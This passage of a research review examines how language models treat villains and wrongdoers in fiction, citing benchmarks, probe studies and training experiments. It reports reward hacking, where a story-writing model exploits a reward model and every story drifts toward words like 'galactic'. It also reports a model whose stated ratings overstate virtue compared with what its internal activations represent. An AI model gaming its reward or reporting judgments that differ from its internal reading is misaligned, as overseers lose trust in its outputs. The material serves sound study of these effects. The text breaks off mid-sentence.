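The prompt probably explains some of the stories' gentleness. A request for a Norwegian story invites local colour and mentions no crime or villain. The stories show how gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, responds to a prompt with little detail. A user who asks for a story about a fraud has already supplied the wrongdoer, so the model has to write what happens to him.

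### Antagonists who give in

An October 2026 experiment on a different problem suggests how training could replace punishment with something milder. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, is about models that learn to raise their scores from a reward model without writing any better.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been post-trained, was trained further to write short stories. At each step, it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and a LitBench reward model trained on people's preferences between stories scored them. Training then made the stories that scored above the average for their prompt more probable and the others less probable.

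When the reward model was used alone, its scores kept rising for 200 steps, but the trained model's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and finished at 54.8. By the end, almost all of the trained model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The remedy, called Dynalize, adds two more models. Every five steps, the first (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent stories with their scores, looks for bad habits that the high-scoring stories share, and can add a penalty for one of them to a list. The second (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) checks every new story against the list. The reward for a story becomes

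reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

and a penalty comes off the list once none of the sampled stories trigger it. With this change the story-writing model finished at 60.5 on the benchmark.

GLM 5.2 wrote 15 distinct penalties for the stories, two of which directly concern wrongdoers. At step 95 it described antagonists and sceptics who confront the hero and then adopt the hero's position within the same scene, often in tears after a short speech. These characters reform without the struggle that would make it believable. At step 135 it described stories in which the protagonist feels guilty about having done harm until someone explains that the harmful act secretly saved many more lives or was a noble sacrifice. None of the five outcomes covers this, because the protagonist turns out to have done nothing wrong, so there is nothing to punish or forgive.

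At step 30, however, GLM 5.2 penalized overlong stories that set up one confrontation or villain after another, each as another chance to show power. So the same training run also produced villains whose role was to lose. It is unclear from the penalty's description whether they get what they deserve or are simply beaten.

Baldo and colleagues plot the frequency of each habit in an appendix but give no percentages for the conversions or the excuses. Each could have appeared in as few as two of the 32 stories, because a penalty needed examples from at least two of the 16 prompts, and there were two stories for each prompt.

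GLM 5.2 was also instructed to report only flaws. Even if half of the stories had ended with a well-prepared and satisfying arrest, the list of penalties would not have included it. The list therefore can't show that conversion was more common than punishment. Some of the later habits may also have appeared only as ways around earlier penalties that were already in force.

The experiment suggests that a reward model trained on people's preferences can give high scores to stories in which the antagonist just gives in. Those stories may have scored well for other reasons, such as their length. But if the antagonists' conversions raised the scores, reward training could make punishment rarer without anyone intending it.

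### Lessons without punishment

Writers have complained for years that models end stories with a moral. In a study by Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023), *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, 17 postgraduate creative-writing students wrote 30 stories with help from GPT-3.5. Several objected to uplifting endings that spelled out the lesson. In one student's draft, an alligator that had attacked the heroine looked sad, almost as if it regretted the attack, and she realized that the gators were not monsters. The student asked for gators that were "not kind but unreadable and neutral". Another student called an outcome moralistic and asked for a cynical story.

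Stories by models much newer than GPT-3.5 still tend to state the lesson. Russell and colleagues found that narrators comment on the theme far more often in stories by 2026 models than in human ones.

Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, tested whether Gemini 3 Flash moralizes during co-writing. They held 24 sessions, one for each combination of four literary forms and six topics. In each session, they told the model that they wanted the hero to realize that lying was the only way to save the day, then judged whether it added a moral lesson or ethical comment that they had not asked for.

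The model moralized in six of 24 sessions. Five of these were on harmless topics, such as making breakfast, and one was on a sensitive topic (a serial killer, a narcissist or a virus). The authors suggest that the model is brief and cautious about sensitive topics and so has fewer chances to moralize. With only 12 sessions of each kind, though, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The authors also rated the sessions themselves and agreed only moderately on what counts as moralizing (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.446, where 1 is perfect agreement).

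In any case, moralizing is weak evidence that a wrongdoer is punished. The story about Sarah and the cats ends with a moral against revenge. Wrongdoers aren't always punished in traditional fables either. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables and short stories with their morals, mostly from the Western tradition. In one, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to whoever removes it. A crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls the bone out. When she asks for the reward, the wolf tells her that she should be grateful to still have her head. The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked," and the wolf goes unpunished.

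Other texts link wrongdoing to bad results much more consistently. For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each story states a rule of conduct, a situation and someone's goal, then describes one way of reaching the goal that follows the rule and one that breaks it, with a likely consequence for each. In one story, the rule is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. If he walks her on the leash, she flops on the floor exhausted when they get home. If he lets her off it, she jumps on a pedestrian, and someone threatens to call animal control.

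The crowdworkers tended to give good acts good consequences and bad acts bad ones. Emelin and colleagues say that this pattern emerged naturally as they collected the stories and is arguably mostly true to life. A classifier can use the pattern to tell whether an act is moral. It was right about 79% to 84% of the time when given only the act, and 98% to 99% of the time when also given the consequence.

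A model that learned from these stories would learn that bad acts have bad consequences, but not necessarily that wrongdoers get what they deserve. The consequences may fall on someone else, as they do on the pedestrian, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't distinguish harm to the wrongdoer from harm to the victim. Measuring how often wrongdoers suffer for their acts would require sorting the dataset's 12,000 bad consequences by who suffers them.

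*TF1-EN-3M* (2025) is a set of three million fables written by small and mid-sized models and intended partly for training even smaller ones. If the villains reform too quickly or are punished too reliably, models trained on the fables may well learn to write villains the same way.

### Why a count needs two numbers

The gpt-4o-mini stories suggest that a model may write few villains, meaning characters who knowingly seek to harm others. (A developer who merely wants to build a hotel doesn't qualify.) A model could write few villains and still be hard on the ones it does write. The following numbers are invented to show how this would work:

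| Invented example | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Stories with a villain | 40 | 15 |
| Stories that punish the villain | 24 | 12 |
| Punishment as a share of all stories | 24% | 12% |
| Punishment as a share of stories with a villain | 60% | 80% |

The share of stories that punish a villain is the product of two probabilities:

P(punishment) = P(villain) × P(punishment given a villain)

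The share of all stories with a punished villain is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for the human stories and 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 for the model stories. Punished villains are half as common in the model stories because fewer of those stories have a villain, but the villains that do appear are punished more often, in 80% of cases compared with 60%.

The second probability is a better measure of how a model treats wrongdoers, but it can still mislead if the model and the human writers write different kinds of stories. Suppose that villains are always punished in crime stories and half of the time in other stories, no matter who writes them, and that 8 of the human writers' 40 villains and 9 of the model's 15 are in crime stories. The human writers then punish 8 + 16 = 24 villains and the model punishes 9 + 3 = 12, as in the table. The gap between 60% and 80% is entirely due to the model putting a larger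 share of its villains in crime stories.

The estimate is also imprecise because so few of the model's stories have villains. With 12 of 15 villains punished, the model's true punishment rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%, a range that includes the 60% rate in human-written stories. Villains appear so rarely that collecting 100 of them would take almost 700 model stories.

Both problems shrink if every writer gets the same prompt and it specifies the villain and the genre, such as a crime story about a man who sets out to ruin his business partner. P(villain) is then close to 1 for both people and models, and nearly all of the remaining difference is in what they do with him. However, the model then has to write a convincing villain, which it may fail or refuse to do.

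## How well models play villains

A model asked to play a man who sets out to ruin his business partner can fail by stepping out of the role to say that it won't help with fraud. It can also play the role badly, so that the man warns his partner about the plan or flies into a rage and gives himself away.

Character fidelity is how closely a character's words and actions match the traits in the prompt. Measuring it is harder than counting refusals because someone has to make that comparison. A low fidelity score can mean either that the model portrayed the character poorly or that it refused. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) therefore measures the two separately, scoring each line of dialogue for fidelity and counting refusals on a different set of questions, some harmless ("How do I kill a python script?") and some not.

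Models seem to rarely refuse outright when asked to write fiction. Those in Russell and colleagues' story collection hardly ever refused, although the prompts weren't designed to test how models handle villains. Most research on villains is about how well models play them.

### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

The main test is a benchmark called Moral RolePlay, which Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Too Good to be Bad*. Its characters come from CoSER, a dataset of scenes and character profiles from 771 books. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each character several traits from a fixed list and one of four moral levels:

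- Level 1, moral paragons: virtuous and altruistic characters, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
- Level 2, flawed but good: characters who mean well but have personal failings or use questionable methods.
- Level 3, egoists: self-serving and manipulative characters who don't necessarily wish anyone harm.
- Level 4, villains: characters who actively seek to harm others or cause chaos, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon.

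On this scale, a man who cheats his partner for the money is an egoist, while one who does it to see her ruined is a villain.

Villains make up only 2.6% of the 54,591 character portrayals that Yi and colleagues labelled. To compare the four moral levels fairly, they built a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level. Their prompt casts the model as an expert actor and gives it the character's name, a profile and a scene. They framed the task as acting so that a poor result would reflect poor acting more than a refusal.

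Another language model, which Yi and colleagues don't name, then rates the performance. It looks for places where the character's words, actions or thoughts contradict the assigned traits, and deducts between 1 point (minor) and 5 points (severe) for each. The character's score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the deductions for that character, Dm is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The Dm term adds to the cost of one very bad lapse. The T term makes up for the fact that a character who speaks more has more chances to slip. CoSER's own scoring has a similar allowance for length, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports that its scores agree less well with human judgements without it.

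One scene from a fantasy novel shows how the scoring works. Maeve, a queen and a master of manipulation, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and highly strategic king. In the novel she tries to seduce him, taking on the shapes of other women, and he turns her down because she is his brother's wife. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, turned the scene into a shouting match. Maeve lost 5 points for giving away the location of a key and 3 for snarling with rage. Erawan lost 4 for revealing sensitive family history and 4 for getting physically aggressive. Each of them therefore has D = 8, but their largest deductions differ:

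Maeve: S = 5 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.15T = 0.5 + 0.15T

Erawan: S = 5 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 + 0.15T = 0.6 + 0.15T

Yi and colleagues don't give the number of turns. If each character spoke ten times, Maeve would score 2.0 and Erawan 2.1.

A longer preprint of the same title by Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also describes how the Chinese model GLM-4.6 played the scene. Its Maeve smiled, probed for weaknesses and alluded to a memory of home, while Erawan deflected with amusement. Each character lost 4 points for a single lapse, which gives a score of 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.15T = 2.6 + 0.15T, where T is the number of turns, or 4.1 with ten turns.

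### The drop comes at egoists

Yi and colleagues tested 18 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They also checked whether the wording of the prompt or the use of reasoning affected the results, using some of the same models. These were the average scores:

| | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
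| Third-person prompt | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| First-person prompt | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Without reasoning | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| With reasoning | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

Telling the model "you are" the character instead of "you are playing" the character made almost no difference. Letting it reason first had little effect either. The difference of 0.02 is too small to support Yi and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning may slightly hinder the portrayal of villains.

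In the paper, models' scores drop by 0.43 points between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, which is nearly three-quarters of the total decline from paragons to villains. Scores fall only another 0.09 points from egoists to villains, and four of the 18 models, including GLM-4.6 and OpenAI's o3, scored slightly higher for villains than for egoists.

A drop of 0.43 is modest. It is slightly less than the deduction for one extra 1-point lapse, and three more turns of dialogue would offset it. Yi and colleagues don't report how many turns the characters at each level spoke, so some of the drop could come from egoists speaking fewer turns.

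The traits suggest that egoists and villains have manipulativeness in common. According to the preprint, 135 of the 200 egoists are labelled manipulative, compared with 154 of the villains and only 6 of the flawed-but-good characters. The cruel label applies to 41 egoists and 181 villains. Scores fall sharply between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, as manipulation becomes common, but barely change between egoists and villains, when cruelty does. This suggests that cruelty is not the main difficulty.

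Models also had trouble acting in a role's self-interest in another benchmark. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which the role's interests conflict with ethical norms. For instance, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. The model must pick one of two options and explain its choice. GPT-4.1 favored the role's interests 59% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 13%. Twelve of the 17 models did so less than half the time, and harder dilemmas hardly changed the pattern.

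The models accepted the role and made a decision rather than refusing, but they usually decided as a conscientious person would. However, many conscientious people work in compliance, so a compliance officer who reports the problem may be in character. GPT-4o wrote the roles' values specifically to oppose the ethical ones, so the results depend partly on how well those values fit the roles.

### Difficult traits and difficult characters

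Yi and colleagues also found that negative traits were associated with an average deduction of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) had especially large deductions, while cruel (3.33) had a smaller one. They conclude that models do worst with traits that contradict their training to be honest and helpful.

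The detailed results in the preprint only partly fit this conclusion. Of the ten most common traits, loyalty, a virtue, had the largest deduction. It averaged 3.74 in villains and 3.43 even in paragons, about the same as manipulativeness in egoists (3.42). The deduction for ambition was 3.03 in flawed-but-good characters but 3.51 in villains. The deduction seems to depend a good deal on the type of character, so a high figure for a trait doesn't show that the trait itself is hard to play.

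Average deductions vary far more between individual villains than between traits. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both listed as malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, and each has only one other listed trait. Yet Kate is among the five hardest villains to play, with an average deduction of 3.70, and Lilith is among the five easiest, with 1.89. The scene, the rest of the profile or the length of the part must account for much of that gap.

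Yi and colleagues think villains with simple motives are easier for models to play than schemers. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, is one of the easiest (1.29). But the hardest, John Beecham in *The Alienist* (3.88), is listed as violent, paranoid, withdrawn, cruel and melancholy, and not as deceitful or manipulative.

Yi and colleagues say that models commonly replace scheming with open aggression, as in the tower scene. They suggest that this happens because safety training discourages deceptive language more strongly than ordinary hostility. This explanation is consistent with the trait counts, but they illustrate the failure with a single scene and don't report how often it happens.

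If models often write schemers who lose their temper and blurt out their plans, villains could be defeated more often, because such schemers are easy to catch. This could happen even if the models have no retributive disposition.

### Can a model judge a villain?

Every score in Moral RolePlay comes from a language model that has probably gone through the same kind of post-training as the models it rates. It might mark villains down for being unpleasant, and it might miss subtle manipulation. For example, Maeve lost 5 points for giving away a key's location, but a clever manipulator could do that as bait.

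Models are worse than people at some of the skills a rater needs. For *PersonaEval* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues showed models two turns of human-written dialogue and asked which of several characters had spoken the second. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Most of the dialogues came from CoSER, which is also the source of the Moral RolePlay characters. Zhou and colleagues kept only cases that another model had found difficult, so models would probably do better on ordinary scenes.

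Agreement between model and human raters varies across studies. In *Persona-Pruner* (2026), 50 people and two models ranked the same role-playing systems, and the rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87). *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) found only moderate agreement on scores (0.56). Neither study was about villains.

The best check on Moral RolePlay is an independent experiment with different characters and some human ratings. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, wrote profiles of 109 characters from well-known films and series and 102 invented ones. GPT-4o rated each character's morality from 1 to 10, and those rated 5 or lower counted as immoral. This group of 105 is much broader than villains and would include many egoists. People who labelled a sample of 40 profiles agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of them.

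Five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Small 3.2, played the characters in two tests judged by GPT-4o. In one, each character answered interview questions. In the other, three characters acted out a scene for 18 turns, and a scene counted as immoral if at least two of the characters were. All five models did worse with immoral characters in both tests. The differences were larger in the scenes, where DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 44.8 to 35.6 and Qwen3-8B's from 24.9 to 18.9. Models did about as well with famous characters as with invented ones, so a lack of knowledge about particular villains probably doesn't explain the lower scores.

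Three people also rated a sample of the performances on a five-point scale. In the scenes, a Qwen3 model averaged 3.19 for moral characters and 2.69 for immoral ones, and Mistral Small averaged 3.63 and 3.39. The human raters saw a gap in the same direction, but only one person rated each performance, and Mistral Small's gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Jun and colleagues then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the profiles so that good characters became bad and bad ones good, keeping the length and style the same. With Qwen3-235B, the good characters' score fell from 38.1 to 15.9 after the rewrite, while the bad characters' score rose only from 29.7 to 33.1. The content of the profile therefore matters, but the newly bad characters scored far below those who had been bad from the start. The rewriting itself may have lowered their score, for example by giving villainous goals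 to someone whose background still suits a hero. Changing only the character's goal gave a smaller but still large fall of about 12 points.

All these models, like the ones in Moral RolePlay, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play villains better.

### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, the part of post-training meant to stop models from giving harmful or dishonest answers. If developers reward honesty and kindness in every conversation, models may stay honest and kind even in roles that call for lies.

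Yi and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from comparing models. They rank 18 models by villain score and compare this ranking with Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The two sets of scores are almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about 0.04. GLM-4.6 ranks first for villains and tenth on Arena. The Claude models, which Yi and colleagues describe as known for strong safety training, rank near the top of Arena but between 10th and 16th for villains.

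A low villain score may only mean that a model is a poor actor in general, so it helps to look at the other levels too:

| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 2.66 | 2.79 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.56 | 2 |
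| Grok 4 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 2.58 | 2.54 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.26 | 3.09 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 36 |
| Qwen3-max | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.33 | 10 |

Qwen3-max ranks last at playing villains, but it also plays paragons badly. Models have the most trouble with the step from flawed-but-good characters to egoists. Scores at this step fell by 0.65 for Qwen3-max and 0.56 for Grok 4, compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the strength of safety training explained these drops, Claude's score should have fallen more than the other two.

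The step from egoists to villains fits the safety-training explanation better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.33 at that step, compared with an average of 0.09. From paragons to villains, scores fell by an average of 0.72 for the four Claude versions and 0.56 for the other 14 models, so the Claude models seem to have somewhat more trouble with villains. But DeepSeek V3 had the largest fall, at 0.85. Nobody has measured how strong each model's safety training was, and Yi and colleagues judge it by reputation.

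A more basic problem is that they tested no base models, which may be just as bad at playing villains.

Villains may also score lower because they are rare in the source data, so models may have had fewer examples to learn from. Another possible reason is that they have more traits, about 6.8 each compared with 6.0 to 6.2 at the other levels, which gives the rater more to find fault with. Either could explain the small drop from egoists to villains, but neither can explain the large drop to egoists, who are more common in the source data than paragons (27.5% against 23.6%) and have the fewest traits of any level.

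A better alternative explanation is that manipulators are harder to write than honest characters, because they have to say one thing while wanting another and keep it up for the whole scene. That would lower the scores of both egoists and villains, even if the writer were a base model or a human beginner.

Jun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training. They tested OLMo 3.1 32B after fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. These were the scores for character fidelity in the scenes:

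| | Moral characters | Immoral characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 |

After fine-tuning, the gap was too small to be statistically significant. DPO then cut the fidelity of immoral characters by almost half while slightly improving that of moral ones. The two versions share the same earlier training, so this is much stronger evidence than a ranking of models from different companies. General difficulty can't easily explain it either, since a model that had merely found manipulators hard should not have become so much worse at them while the rest of its acting improved. (In stories, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that most of the loss of conflict came earlier, during fine-tuning.)

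The result supports a version of Yi and colleagues' explanation in which preference training is the cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. DPO reinforces whatever the preferred answers have in common, which may include a helpful tone as well as harmlessness. Separating the two would require repeating the training without the safety-related examples and checking whether the model plays villains better. Jun and colleagues' comparison also covers only one model family and starts from a fine-tuned model, so it leaves out any damage done before that point.

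Some of the difference was there before DPO. The fine-tuned version already scored 4.5 points lower for immoral characters on an average of fidelity, how human the characters seemed, and story quality. Jun and colleagues point out that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be hard to write regardless of training.

### Getting a better villain

Jun and colleagues tried to improve how Qwen3-8B plays villains by firmly telling it to stay in character. Its average score rose slightly for immoral scenes, from 18.9 to 19.7, but fell for moral scenes, from 24.9 to 23.3.

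They got better results by changing how the model picks its words. Their method, which they call field-aware contrastive decoding, runs the model twice for each token. One run uses the full character profile. The other uses a cleaned-up profile without the parts that a classifier considers immoral. For Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty, the cleaned-up profile leaves out his goal of building a criminal empire but keeps his exceptional control over his emotions. Each run gives every possible next token a score, z, and the method combines them:

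z(new) = z(full) + α × (z(full) − z(clean))

With α = 0, the model writes from the full profile as usual. Jun and colleagues used α = 1, which adds the difference between the two runs once more. If Moriarty's criminal goal makes a veiled threat slightly more likely, the method makes it more likely still, but it doesn't boost words that are equally likely under both profiles.

Fidelity scores for immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 with Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 with Mistral Small. Scores for moral characters changed much less. Human raters also preferred the new immoral characters, clearly for Qwen3 (from 2.69 to 3.25) but only slightly for Mistral Small (from 3.39 to 3.47). A safety classifier flagged more lines as unsafe than before, but still fewer than 0.7%.

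This result also partly addresses the concern that raters are biased. If GPT-4o had simply given nicer characters higher scores, making characters more villainous should have lowered their scores. GPT-4o can evidently distinguish better villains from worse ones, though it could still score villains more harshly than heroes.

Training can also shift a model towards its role. Lai and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on examples of characters acting on their roles' values. Both models then took the role's side more often in all eight role categories, and their scores on general tests of knowledge and maths changed little. Asking the models to reason step by step had a small and unreliable effect, much as in Moral RolePlay.

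Contrastive decoding is the more informative of these remedies because it involves no training and can only amplify a difference that the profile already makes to the model's predictions. Qwen3-8B must therefore have represented at least part of what would make Moriarty convincing, even when it played him badly.

Models can also state a villain's values when asked. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model answered a moral values questionnaire while playing eight toxic characters, one of them a preacher obsessed with punishing the impure. They consistently gave low scores to care and fairness. Acting on such values through a whole scene seems to be harder. Jun and colleagues found that models kept up an immoral character's personality traits, such as extraversion, fairly well, but did worst at keeping up bad goals and morals. Performances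 alone can't show how much of the malice a model represents internally, which the probe study *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) examines.

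## Whether malice is missing from the model or withheld

Suppose a user asks a language model why a man reported his colleague's fraud. The model answers that he wanted to do the right thing, and doesn't suggest that he might have wanted to see the colleague suffer. On one account, the malice is missing, meaning that nothing inside the model represented a wish to harm. On the other, the malice is withheld, because the model did represent such a wish but training keeps it out of the answer. Withholding here means only that what is active inside the model differs from what it writes, whether or not the omission is deliberate.

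If malice is missing from the model, a story about a man who ruins his business partner should improve a lot once the prompt explains why he hates her. If malice is withheld, the model already represents the hatred, and weakening the effect of training on the output should be enough to bring it out. Neither account explains why models often replace scheming with open aggression, since a villain who shouts threats is plainly malicious but lacks deceit.

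The two explanations also differ on whether a model could be vengeful without showing it. Suppose a model writes an ending in which the partner forgives the cheat. If malice is missing, the model has no hidden wish to see him suffer. If it is withheld, the model may represent such a wish even as it writes the forgiveness, and that wish could affect what the model does where training has less influence.

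### A whistleblower's motives

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, by Xiaoyan Wu and Fan Shi, is the most direct test of the two accounts. It uses a scenario that the psychologist Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues had already given to people. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and tells nobody, the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper, depending on the version. Readers then rate 12 statements about Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), three for each of four motives:

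- Duty: Bauer "wanted to do the right thing".
- Concern for others: Bauer "wanted to help others".
- Self-interest: Bauer wanted to gain an advantage.
- Intent to harm: Bauer "wanted to humiliate others".

Wu and Shi call both self-interest and intent to harm malevolent, but self-interest would make Bauer an egoist, and only intent to harm would make him a villain.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), an earlier study of the same scenario, compared five models with people. The models' average judgements of Bauer's character rose and fell across the four versions much as people's did (correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in one of the two comparisons). But the models attributed more altruistic, less self-interested and less hostile motives to him than people did.

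Wu and Shi found the same pattern in Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model that answered as simulated members of the public. When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It rated his intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower in all four versions. Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated Bauer higher on concern and lower on malice when he reported. When he kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, including duty, so it does not simply rate everyone favorably.

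Bauer exposes a wrongdoer who may well be punished as a result, so the ratings also show how Gemma interprets someone who brings about punishment. It mostly interprets him as doing his duty, and hardly ever as wanting to hurt the culprit.

### Two readings on one scale

Ratings alone can't show whether malice is missing from the model or withheld, because either would produce a low rating. Wu and Shi therefore compared each rating with a measurement taken inside the model.

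Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means that the activations resemble those the model produced when processing texts about a particular concept.

To train a probe for each motive, Wu and Shi wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing only the motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he does it because he believes in following rules, because the dog is alone all day, because he hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. Tom's action is the same in all four versions, so the probe can't use it to identify the motive.

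For each statement about Bauer, Wu and Shi stopped Gemma just before it would have written its answer. They applied the probe to the activations at that point. They also took the probability of each digit from 1 to 6 and calculated the average rating that those probabilities imply. They then put both measurements on a common scale:

index = (reading − average for texts stating the opposite motive) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite motive)

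The opposite of intent to harm is duty, and the opposite of self-interest is concern for others. An index of 1 means a text shows as much of the motive as texts that state it outright, and 0 means it shows only as much as texts that state the opposite. For example, with invented numbers, if texts that state an intent to harm have an average rating of 3.5 and texts that state duty average 1.0, a text rated 1.5 has an index of (1.5 − 1.0) / (3.5 − 1.0) = 0.2.

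If Gemma withholds malice, the index for the rating should be lower than the index for the internal reading, whereas both should be low and about equal if malice is missing. Wu and Shi preregistered this test, publishing the hypotheses and the decision rule before generating the 200 new simulated respondents per version used in it. The rule applied to the versions in which Bauer goes to the compliance department or the authorities.

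### Little malice inside, extra virtue in the answer

These were the results, with 0 for the opposite motive and 1 for the stated motive:

| | Compliance department: internal | Compliance department: rating | Authorities: internal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
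| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the internal readings were low and did not differ significantly from the ratings, which counts against withholding under the registered rule. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were far above the internal readings. Gemma rated Bauer higher on duty than it rated people in texts that state duty outright.

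The result for intent to harm is less secure than the one for self-interest. Wu and Shi resampled the 70 events 10,000 times, refitting the probe each time, and got 95% intervals for the difference of −0.12 to 0.06 and −0.15 to 0.06. Both include zero, but the original estimates, −0.12 and −0.15, are at the bottom of the intervals, so refitting nearly always made the shortfall smaller or reversed it. If resampling itself caused this shift, one standard correction is to flip each interval around its original estimate. This gives about −0.30 to −0.12 and −0.36 to −0.15, which exclude zero. Gemma may therefore withhold a little malice, though much less than the virtue it adds.

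To check that the probe could detect malice, Wu and Shi also added a sentence saying that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt. The internal index rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 across the four versions, which shows that the probe works. The index for the rating ranged from 0.52 to 1.02, so in at least one version the rating fell well short of the internal reading, as would be expected if the model withheld malice from its rating. In a preliminary check on the newspaper version, Gemma's average rating was 2.06, roughly "disagree", even though the text stated the malice. Wu and Shi used these versions only to validate their method and did not test the gap, which matters for fiction because prompts usually state a villain's malice.

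The probe for self-interest may miss self-interest that a text only implies. When Wu and Shi added that Bauer and Schmitt were rivals for a position, Gemma's rating of Bauer's self-interest rose by 0.50 on the index, but the probe's internal reading rose by only 0.03.

### What a grudge changes

The probe for intent to harm did better with implied motives. A sentence giving Bauer a reason to resent Schmitt raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

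The effect was much larger when Gemma could answer in its own words. In a similar scenario, an insurance employee named Stephan learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Brotzeller and colleagues had asked 201 people why he acted that way. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of four versions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

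Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers named a hostile motive, such as getting back at the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's. When the scenario gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left it at 0% to 7%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise.

Answer length may explain part of the original gap. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, and Gemma named fewer motives of every kind. When Stephan went to the authorities, people named 1.6 of the four motives on average and Gemma named 0.6. Gemma also mentioned duty less often than people did (35% compared with 74%), although it had overstated duty in the ratings. Gemma may therefore overstate duty only when it has a flattering statement to agree with.

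The grudge result rules out a blanket ban on mentioning malice. It fits a model that leaves malice out by default but readily adds it when given a reason. The version with the grudge was never given to people, so it is unclear whether Gemma's 55% to 93% is more or less than they would have written. For fiction, the result suggests that explaining what a character resents may work better than calling him vengeful. Leaving malice out by default can't fully explain weak villains, though, because the character profiles in role-play tests already supply it.

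### Steering the ratings

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes too. Wu and Shi calculated the average activations for texts stating a motive and for texts stating its opposite, and added a multiple of the difference just before Gemma answered:

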